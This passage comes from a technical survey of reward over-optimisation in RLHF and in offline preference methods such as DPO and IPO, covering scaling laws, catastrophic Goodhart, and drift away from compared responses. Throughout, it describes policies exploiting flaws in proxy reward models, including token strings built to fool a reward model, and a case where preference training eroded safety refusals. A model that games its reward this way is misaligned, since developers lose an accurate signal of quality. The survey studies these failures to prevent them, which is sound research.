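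The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right at very small budgets, because it implies that reward rises infinitely fast with KL at $d = 0$. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this but kept the formula because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less orderly. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", the traditional answer, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, and the experiment cannot detect them.

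### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In the reinforcement-learning runs, $a$ could be held constant across proxy sizes, and only $b$ fell as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. The formula for the peak's location has $b$ inside an exponential, so a small change in $b$ moves the peak substantially. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL at the peak, from 20 to 41 nats, and raises the gold reward there by a quarter.

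Gao and colleagues suggest that $a$ reflects regressional error and $b$ mostly reflects extremal error. If so, a larger proxy is better mainly because it is more accurate on unfamiliar responses. This interpretation fits the curves, but they did not test it separately.

The size of the policy made less difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both reached their peak gold reward at nearly the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although a stronger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. This suggests that the useful budget depends more on the proxy than on the policy, though two policy sizes are thin evidence for a general rule.

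More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons hardly improved a proxy's accuracy, but training on 8,000 different ones clearly did. However, $a$ and $b$ did not follow a clean trend as the dataset grew, so the experiments gave no rule for setting the KL budget from the amount of data.

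As the previous section described, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The extra proxy reward it produced did not raise the gold score, although in theory a penalty should help, because the exact solution of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL. PPO's limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues say they do not know why.

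### The same hump without a reward model

In a 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with offline losses such as DPO, even though these have no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. They trained openly available Pythia language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 compared summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), and tried seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and model size. The SLiC loss is $\max(0,\,1-\beta h_\theta)$, so it stops pushing a pair apart once $\beta h_\theta$ reaches 1.

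GPT-4 judged the summaries in place of a gold reward model, comparing the policy's summary with the one in the dataset for each of 256 held-out posts. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip in a single run is weak evidence of a real decline. The stronger evidence is that win rates rose with KL and then fell for all three losses. DPO and SLiC also produced this kind of curve with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a dataset of conversations with an assistant.

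Many runs with a small $\beta$ reached their highest win rate after a quarter of the dataset, and then the win rate fell while the KL kept growing. A quarter of the dataset is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The checkpoints are too far apart to locate the peak exactly, but the decline began before the policy had seen any comparison twice, so it cannot come from memorising repeated examples.

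IPO degraded less than DPO and SLiC and ended at a lower KL for the same $\beta$. This is consistent with the argument that IPO's finite target gap restrains the policy in a way DPO's loss does not. Because $\beta$ enters each loss differently, comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ is not quite fair, but IPO's flatter curve against KL does not depend on matching $\beta$.

Larger models also degraded less. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further and began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly mattered, but they held the proxy fixed while they varied the policy. With an offline loss, the implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models held up better in their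 experiments.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to their results, with the win rate in place of the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. The best-of-$n$ formula, which is quadratic in $d$, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data therefore support a hump in the win rate as $d$ increases, but they do not favour either formula. Neither can hold at arbitrarily large KL, because both eventually fall without limit and a win rate cannot go below zero.

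Response length explains part of the decline. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the log ratio between the trained and reference policies length alone could explain. It explained more in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when the KL budget was small. They propose that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget learns the simplest feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. When they added a length penalty to the loss for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the frontier changed, but true reward still rose and then fell, and the pattern may have worsened, so the policy must have been exploiting other features as well.

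Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred response was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who wants to stop at the peak therefore has to sample responses from the policy and evaluate them during training, even if the training itself is offline.

### How the useful budget grows with data

Aouad and colleagues took up the question that Gao and colleagues had left open, namely how far a given number of comparisons can carry a policy. Their answer is the limit from the previous section, $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\,\ln(1+2pM)\}}$, for normally distributed true rewards, a budget of $K$ nats, $M$ comparisons and a share $p$ of responses that suit a given prompt. Its first half, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, is the square-root limit. The proof of the second half starts from the compared responses, of which there are at most $2M$. Any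 other response has an expected reward equal to the average. Let $Z$ be the highest reward, relative to the average, among compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if none of them is above average. No policy can gain more than $\mathbb{E}[Z]$. For any $t>0$, each compared response that suits the prompt adds $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ on average to an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$. There are at most $2pM$ such responses on average, and the case $Z=0$ adds 1, which is no larger than what each of them adds. Therefore

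$$\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le \ln(1+2pM) + \tfrac12 t^2\sigma^2$$

The left-hand side is at least $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]$, by Jensen's inequality, so dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies. Label noise does not affect the argument.

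Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come fairly close to this limit. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once, which gives a complete ranking, and the policy picks the best suitable response. For large budgets and datasets, this policy gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Because $\ln\sqrt{2M}$ is half of $\ln(2M)$, the gain and the limit differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$.

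The gap is wider for small datasets. If every response suits the prompt, 300 comparisons are enough to rank 25 responses. The best of 25 is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, while the limit is 3.6. If the labels contain no errors, a knockout tournament could use the same number of comparisons to find the best of 301 responses, for a gain of about 2.9. The theorem doesn't cover tournaments, because each round depends on earlier results, but this example shows how much the choice of pairs can matter.

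The recommended KL budget grows like $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget misses available reward, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Because this growth is logarithmic, extra reward takes much more data. Raising the limit from three standard deviations to four takes about 33 times as many comparisons.

To test the dependence on $M$, the researchers used their 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts to enlarge the training set. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, chose among them with best-of-$n$, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$. They also tried reweighting the responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, which imitates the optimal policy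 of the KL-penalised objective.

For the smallest proxy and best-of-$n$, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$, so slow, logarithmic growth is well supported. The square root is less certain, because a line in $\ln M$ reached 99.0%. Statistical tests distinguished $\ln M$ from $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but not for the smallest. With enough noise to change about a third of the labels, the fits in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fell to about 95% or 96%, and $\ln M$ fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

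These results support the formula more than the explanation behind it. In the proof, all the gain comes from choosing responses in the dataset, but none of the experiment's test prompts had appeared in training, so the gain there came from the proxy generalising to new prompts and responses. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough measure of such generalisation, but they did not measure it. The gold scores were also not quite normally distributed for the four prompts they inspected. They trained no policies, so their evidence comes from selecting and reweighting the reference policy's samples, up to about 8 nats of KL.

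### A limit that levels off and a curve that falls

As $K$ grows with $M$ fixed, the limit rises and then stays flat, while the measured gold reward rises and then falls. The two are compatible because the limit concerns the best policy within $K$ nats, which may use fewer than $K$, so a larger budget can never make the best available policy worse. In the length example, with 12.5 nats available, the best policy obtainable from the proxy uses only 3.1 and has a true reward of 1.25, while the policy that maximises the proxy uses all 12.5 and has a true reward of zero.

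The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' construction would not cause such a fall, because it scores every response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. The average proxy reward therefore equals the average true reward under any policy, and optimising one optimises the other. A response that nobody has compared receives the average score, so optimisation does not push the policy towards it. A neural reward model, by contrast, extends the patterns it has learned to unfamiliar responses, and may give its highest scores to responses that the data provide no information about. Offline losses can fail in a similar way, since they leave the probabilities of some responses unconstrained.

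The theorem therefore shows only that KL beyond $\ln(1+2pM)$ cannot help. Experiments on real proxies and the methods that optimise them show that the extra KL does harm.

### Heavy-tailed error

In the curves so far, the gold reward rose before it fell, so a small budget was safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this early rise can disappear if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

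They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes. The construction leaves the policy almost unchanged but makes it produce responses with a proxy reward above some huge threshold $t$ with probability $c/t$. These responses add at least $c$ to the average. If their original probability was $q$, the cost is roughly

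$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{q}$$

Suppose that the chance of a proxy reward above $t$ is $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, and that we want to raise the average proxy reward by 10. With $t = 10{,}000$, the policy must produce responses with rewards above $t$ once in 1,000 times, which uses about 0.09 nats of KL divergence. With $t$ at one million, once in 100,000 times is enough, and this uses only 0.01 nats. If the rewards were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the same increase would take at least 2.5 nats.

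This does not improve the true reward. The policy behaves as before on all but a tiny share of responses, which training favoured for their error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is not itself heavy-tailed, its average can change only slightly when the KL is small. They use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this result, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the true reward ends up no better than before training. A high proxy reward can therefore be misleading even when the KL is small.

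The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a KL penalty would increase both the reward and the KL. The problem cannot occur when the reward is bounded, and the preference probabilities that IPO uses lie between 0 and 1.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if error and true reward are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. A fall in the gold reward means at least one of these conditions does not hold. In the length example, the error depends on the same feature as the quality, so the two are not independent. They say independence does not seem to hold in practice either.

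Heavy tails seem a less likely cause of the measured humps. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed, but its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers then searched directly for strings with very high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have used about 13 nats of a policy's KL budget and raised its average proxy reward by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed, and future reward models may differ.

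Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL with the Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

The KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so an enormous ratio on very few responses barely changes it. The Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio. In the example with $t$ at one million, the KL is 0.01 nats and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 977. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence limits the average proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, in which the chance of exceeding $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to scale, for some $\theta>0$.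 This limit does not guarantee that the true reward will rise.

Their experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy and a stronger reward model as the gold standard. Ordinary proxies appear light-tailed, so they made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which leaves every ranking unchanged. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold reward rose and typically levelled off. They saw a similar contrast with unaltered rewards when they trained a policy to find token strings that fool a reward model.

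It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the treatment of extreme ratios. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ for every penalty, and the Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL between the same two policies. The penalty in the Rényi runs was therefore at least as strong for the same drift, and those runs may have been stable partly because the policy stayed closer to the reference. Comparing the divergences with $\beta$ tuned for each would help separate the two effects.

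## What an update does when responses are fixed and when they are freshly sampled

True reward rises and then falls under offline losses as well as under reinforcement learning, but different updates move the policy along that curve. A single gradient step makes the difference concrete. On one compared pair, DPO changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

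where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The bracket is the direction that widens the gap between the log probabilities of the winner and the loser. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$ is a weight, which is one half at the start of training and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. IPO has the same bracket, but its weight is proportional to $1/(2\beta) - h_\theta$ and turns negative once the gap passes the target. Online training uses the same formulas on a pair that the current policy has just generated.

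### A stored pair and a response outside the data

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The dataset contains only one judgement, that A beats B. The offline loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so every policy that makes A three times as likely as B has the same loss. The table lists two such policies below the reference policy.

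| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss at $\beta=1$ | KL (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Probability moves from B to A | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.575 |
| Probability moves to C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 1.39 | −0.65 |

The last policy uses almost twelve times as much KL as the one above it and ends up a full point worse than the reference policy. IPO does not distinguish them either. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) states the general problem that no theorem establishes how much a fall in the DPO loss raises the expected reward.

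Whether training would reach the bad policy depends on the network. A softmax turns one number per response, its logit, into probabilities. If each response had its own adjustable logit, the DPO step would raise A's logit, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was three times as likely as B, the policy would be (0.684, 0.228, 0.088). C would be slightly less likely than before, so the policy would not drift towards C.

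A language model's logits are not independent in this way. The model computes a hidden vector from the text so far, and each token's logit is the inner product of that hidden vector with the token's own vector. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this affects a preference update. If A, B and C are single tokens with vectors $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$, the update moves the hidden vector along $w_A - w_B$. Every token's logit, including C's, then changes in proportion to the inner product of its vector with $w_A - w_B$.

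With $w_A = (2,1)$, $w_B = (2,0)$ and $w_C = (0,3)$, a hidden vector of $(0.752, 0)$ gives the reference probabilities in the table. The difference $w_A - w_B$ is $(0,1)$, and each unit of movement in this direction adds 1 to A's logit, nothing to B's and 3 to C's. If only the hidden vector changes, A's probability first rises to 47% and then falls. When A is three times as likely as B, the policy is (0.30, 0.10, 0.60), with an average reward of −0.30 and a KL of 0.80 nats. C gained probability, although it was not in any comparison, because its vector lies in the direction that separates A from B.

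Razin and colleagues saw this happen in three real models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They used DPO to train each model on a single prompt, which asked it to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. When the smallest model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. "No" and "Never" have much in common, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share, and the direction that remains may have little to do with negation.

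Responses of many tokens can drift in another way. Once two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different prefixes, so the push up and the push down act on different next-token distributions and no longer cancel. A push down on one token raises the logits of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a step of size one pushes down the third. The new probabilities are about 96%, 4% and 0.2%. The second token loses more than half its probability, although the update targeted only the third.

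*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds it strongest when the rejected response is already improbable. DPO's shrinking weight should help, since it reduces the influence of pairs that the policy already separates well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, argues that the weight often does not shrink enough. A rejected response in a fixed dataset stays there however improbable it becomes, whereas a freshly sampled one is seldom very improbable, because the current policy has just produced it.

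### The same step on a fresh pair

If the current policy instead generates both responses, 19% of pairs contain C at least once when that policy is the reference policy. At the bad policy in the table, 96% do, so C can hardly become common without entering the training data.

Suppose the bad policy generates A and C, and the proxy ranks A higher. The gap $h_\theta$ for this pair is $\ln(0.15/0.45) - \ln(0.80/0.10) = -\ln 24$. At $\beta = 1$, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for another pair in which A beats B. The update is therefore large, and it pushes C down. (A pair made up of C twice has no effect, because the two halves of the bracket cancel. With so few possible responses, this would happen 64% of the time.)

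Shared parameters cause side effects even when responses are freshly sampled. In the small network above, preferring A to C moves the hidden vector along $(2,-2)$. For each unit of movement, A's logit rises by 2 and C's falls by 6, but B's rises by 4. The update therefore makes B more likely relative to A, even though A is preferred to B. Later batches will contain more pairs of A and B, which can correct this mistake. Offline training cannot correct C in the same way because no stored pair contains it.

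All this assumes that the proxy ranks C correctly, but the proxy was trained on the same dataset, in which C never appears. If it wrongly ranks C above A, the update raises C's probability, so the next batch contains more of C and later updates reinforce the error.

This could easily happen in the toy network. Suppose the proxy scores a response by taking the inner product of the same token vectors with a learned direction. Training on "A beats B" gives the direction $(0,1)$, so A, B and C score 1, 0 and 3. A proxy with the same features as the policy would therefore make the same mistake as the offline update. Online training helps with C only if the proxy generalises better than the policy's own update, perhaps because it has learned from comparisons on other prompts that responses like C are bad.

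### Many policies fit the same comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues give an argument that extends the three-response case to any finite dataset. Put the log ratios between the trained and reference policies in one long vector $u$, with an entry for every combination of prompt and response. A comparison is then a vector $q_i$ with $+1$ in the winner's entry, $-1$ in the loser's and zeros elsewhere, and the offline loss is

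$$\sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^{\top} u\big)$$

where $g$ is $-\log\sigma$ for DPO and a squared error for IPO. Adding to $u$ any vector $v$ with $q_i^\top v = 0$ for every comparison leaves the loss as it was. There is an enormous number of such vectors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ responses of 50 tokens to a single prompt, while the summarisation dataset in their experiments has 92,000 comparisons in total.

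One such vector lowers the log probability of every compared response to a prompt by the same amount. Because probabilities sum to one, responses outside the dataset must gain what the compared ones lose, but the loss doesn't determine which of them gain. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset in which A beats B once and B beats A once. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the two remain equally likely. With a third response C outside the dataset, both the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) and policies arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1) meet this condition. A common shift leaves the loss unchanged in any dataset, including those without conflicting comparisons. The conflict in this example only gives DPO a finite minimum, which it lacks when comparisons are unanimous.

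Counting the policies that fit the data does not show which of them training will find. The argument also assumes that every log ratio can be adjusted freely, whereas a network's shared parameters rule out most combinations. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons is just as undetermined for responses outside them. But in the classical pipeline, a second stage with its own KL penalty turns the learned reward into a policy, while offline training leaves the policy itself undetermined.

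Rafailov and colleagues built a model small enough to track every possible response, so that they could see where the probability goes. Each response was a path through a tree, made up of three choices with three options each, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained the policy, a small recurrent network, to imitate three sequences and then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single comparison between two of them, with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

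Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the comparison and tended to collect on a few of them. The winning sequence often lost probability too. The results were noisy. In one DPO run with $\beta = 0.1$, the winner kept much of its probability, but three repetitions with the same settings spread the probability differently, as expected if many policies fit equally well. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data, and it can't show whether the drift is harmful because its sequences have no true rewards.

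### Why preferred responses become less likely

In larger models, too, researchers often find that the probability of the preferred responses falls during offline training. Tang and colleagues measured these likelihoods in their tests comparing online and offline training, which a later section discusses. The probability can fall because the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which widens if both become less likely but the rejected one falls faster.

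If each response had its own independent logit, an update on a pair could never lower the winner's probability. The winner's log probability would change in proportion to $1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)$, which is never negative. The fall therefore comes from shared parameters or from updates on other pairs. Razin and colleagues derive a score for how strongly a given pair should cause this fall. They sum the model's hidden vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the winner's sum. The score is high when the model represents the two responses similarly.

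They tested it by training on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred responses lost more probability when the score was higher, and gained probability on the lowest-scoring pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

A fall can also be a matter of bookkeeping. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before preference training, so those responses look like samples from it. The average log ratio over them is then approximately

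$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is zero at the start and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes, whether or not the change is an improvement. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this reversed KL and found that win rate rose and then fell, as in their main curves. Preferred responses were therefore losing probability while the policy was still improving.

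Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, argue that this reasoning starts from an unrealistic premise. More often the reference policy generates both responses in a pair, and then the preferred ones are not typical samples from it. Their alternative explanation is that the best response may lie outside the data. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have a single feature, equal to the reward, with values of 1, 2 and 3. The policy can only reweight responses by $e^{w\cdot\text{feature}}$. In the data, the second response is preferred to the first, so DPO raises $w$. At $w = 1$ the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred response has fallen from 33% to 24%, but the policy is much better because the third response, which has the highest reward, is now the most likely.

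Song and colleagues prove that DPO can do this whenever rewards and log probabilities are linear in known features and the data cover those features well enough. The same extrapolation would do harm if the feature were length and the best length were 2. In the earlier example with A, B and C, if C had a reward of 2 instead of −1, the bad policy would be the best in the table, with an average reward of 1.75, but the loss, the KL and the fall in A's probability would not change. The likelihood of preferred responses is therefore a poor guide to quality unless we also know which responses gained probability.

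There is some evidence that the push against losers can be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates it from the push towards winners and finds that, late in DPO training, the push against losers shapes outputs on inputs unlike the training data. That may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that the displaced probability often goes to acceptable responses.

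In their safety experiment, they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, but both models came to refuse less often. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training used pairs of responses that each model had generated before training and a judge had labelled. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the update separated two similar answers, like "No" and "Never". Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop.

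The models had generated these pairs themselves, so the failure did not come from using another model's responses. The pairs came from the current policy at the first update and became stale as the policy changed. If the models had kept generating new pairs, the compliant answers would probably have appeared among them, and the judge would have marked those answers as losers.

### A ceiling on KL online and none offline

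Song and colleagues prove that an offline loss can leave the KL unbounded. They assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry with a bounded true reward $r^*$ and that the reference policy generates both responses in every pair. They also assume that the squared error of the implicit reward, averaged over responses from the reference policy, is at most $\varepsilon$. This last assumption favours DPO, because their implicit reward includes the constant $\beta\log Z(x)$, which comparisons cannot determine.

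The remaining condition is global coverage, which holds if there is a finite number $C$ such that no policy gives any response more than $C$ times its probability under the reference policy. It fails if the reference policy gives some response zero probability. By the theorem, some policy then satisfies every assumption about learning but has an infinite KL.

The proof again uses three responses, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. It starts from the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective and lowers the implicit reward of those two responses by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which keeps the error within its limit. Their probabilities shrink by a factor of $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the third response receives the remaining probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward error of $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.01$, this is 9.5%. The third response has zero probability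 under the reference policy, so the KL is infinite. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, even for policies that achieve the lowest possible loss.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so its KL is never infinite. If the third response had a reference probability of one in a million, it would add about 1.1 nats to the KL, but $C$ would be at least a million. Under global coverage, Song and colleagues guarantee that DPO falls short of the optimal policy by at most a multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is a very weak guarantee when $C$ is that large. For long responses, $C$ is far larger still.

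Online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a ceiling under one extra assumption, that the learned reward $\hat r$ always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference policy is one of the policies available and has zero KL, so the policy that maximises the penalised objective must do at least as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

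With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL cannot exceed 20 nats, whatever the data. The reference policy therefore needs to cover only policies within that distance, a condition Song and colleagues call partial coverage. The online shortfall is again a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, but the constant is now the largest probability ratio among those nearby policies, which is at most $C$ and may be much smaller.

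The contrast depends partly on assuming that the learned reward is bounded and DPO's implicit reward is not. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the online policy would fail in the same way if the learned reward could be infinite for a response outside the data. They defend the assumption by pointing out, fairly, that developers routinely clip or normalise learned rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a log ratio with no natural bound. However, the ceiling applies to the exact maximiser of a KL-penalised objective, so it does not cover online DPO, or PPO without a penalty. A budget of 20 nats is also large. In the earlier example about summary length, the gain in true reward had vanished well before that point.

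The KL is an average over the trained policy's own responses, which a stored dataset does not contain. Online training supplies these responses, and they need no labels. Most responses from the bad policy in the first table would be C, each with a log ratio of $\ln 8$, or 2.1 nats, so a KL penalty would push C down although nobody had judged it. Among policies that make A three times as likely as B, the KL is lowest when C has 11%, close to its original 10%. HyPO, which a later section describes, adds such a sampled penalty to DPO.

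### How DPO and IPO hold the policy back

Without fresh samples, only the shape of the loss, the learning rate and the stopping point can restrain the policy. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write DPO, IPO and SLiC as convex functions of the same quantity, $\beta h_\theta$, and show that the restraint depends on how each function behaves when that quantity is large. DPO's loss keeps falling, SLiC's becomes flat and IPO's rises again.

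They also show that this restraint generally differs from a KL penalty. Expanding the rescaled IPO loss makes the difference visible:

$$(\beta h_\theta - 1)^2 = 1 - 2\beta h_\theta + \beta^2 h_\theta^2$$

The second term widens the gap and the third restrains it, but the third is averaged over stored pairs. The two trained policies in the first table both have $h_\theta^2 = 1.21$, but their KLs are 0.12 and 1.39 nats.

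*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) compared DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 770-million-parameter model and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. The experiments tried each loss with $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Under DPO, the policy's win rate against its starting point peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. Under IPO, it rose about as fast and then stayed high. Both losses lowered the likelihood of preferred and rejected responses, but DPO lowered it much more steeply.

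By the end of training, the average gap between winner and loser was about 73 nats under DPO and 4.7 under IPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value chosen for DPO, a pair with a gap of 73 gets a weight of only 0.0007. DPO's updates had nearly vanished by then, but the policy had already moved a very long way, and nothing in the loss pulls it back. IPO's loss does pull the gap back towards a target, though loosely. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value shown for IPO, the target is 2, and the measured gap was more than twice that.

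A theorem in the same paper connects the gap to the quality of the policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. For a trained policy whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}$$

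Here $R$ is the largest gap, $c$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $C$ measures how well the data cover the responses that $\pi^*$ would give. This KL is the distance from the ideal policy, not the budget spent since the reference policy. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas DPO's logistic loss flattens as the gap grows. With the measured values, $c$ is 2.0 for IPO and 0.00066 for DPO, and $e^R$ is about 100 for IPO and more than $10^{31}$ for DPO. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for DPO at the end of training. This does not prove that the policy is bad, but in this experiment the win rate also collapsed.

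Agarwal and colleagues also removed the reference policy from both losses, leaving only the ratio between the winner's and the loser's current probabilities. The final gaps hardly changed, at about 73 for the logistic loss and 4.9 for the squared loss, and summaries became slightly but consistently worse under the squared loss. In this experiment, the choice of loss function restrained the policy far more than including $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did.

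However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither DPO nor IPO keeps the probability of any single response close to its reference value. A squared loss also does not change the coverage constant $C$ in the theorem, because $C$ depends on which responses the dataset contains.

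## Online and offline training compared at equal KL

A fresh sample can correct a bad update, but only if the proxy ranks it correctly. The algebra therefore doesn't show whether online or offline training gains more reward at the same KL. In May 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment that measured this.

### The design

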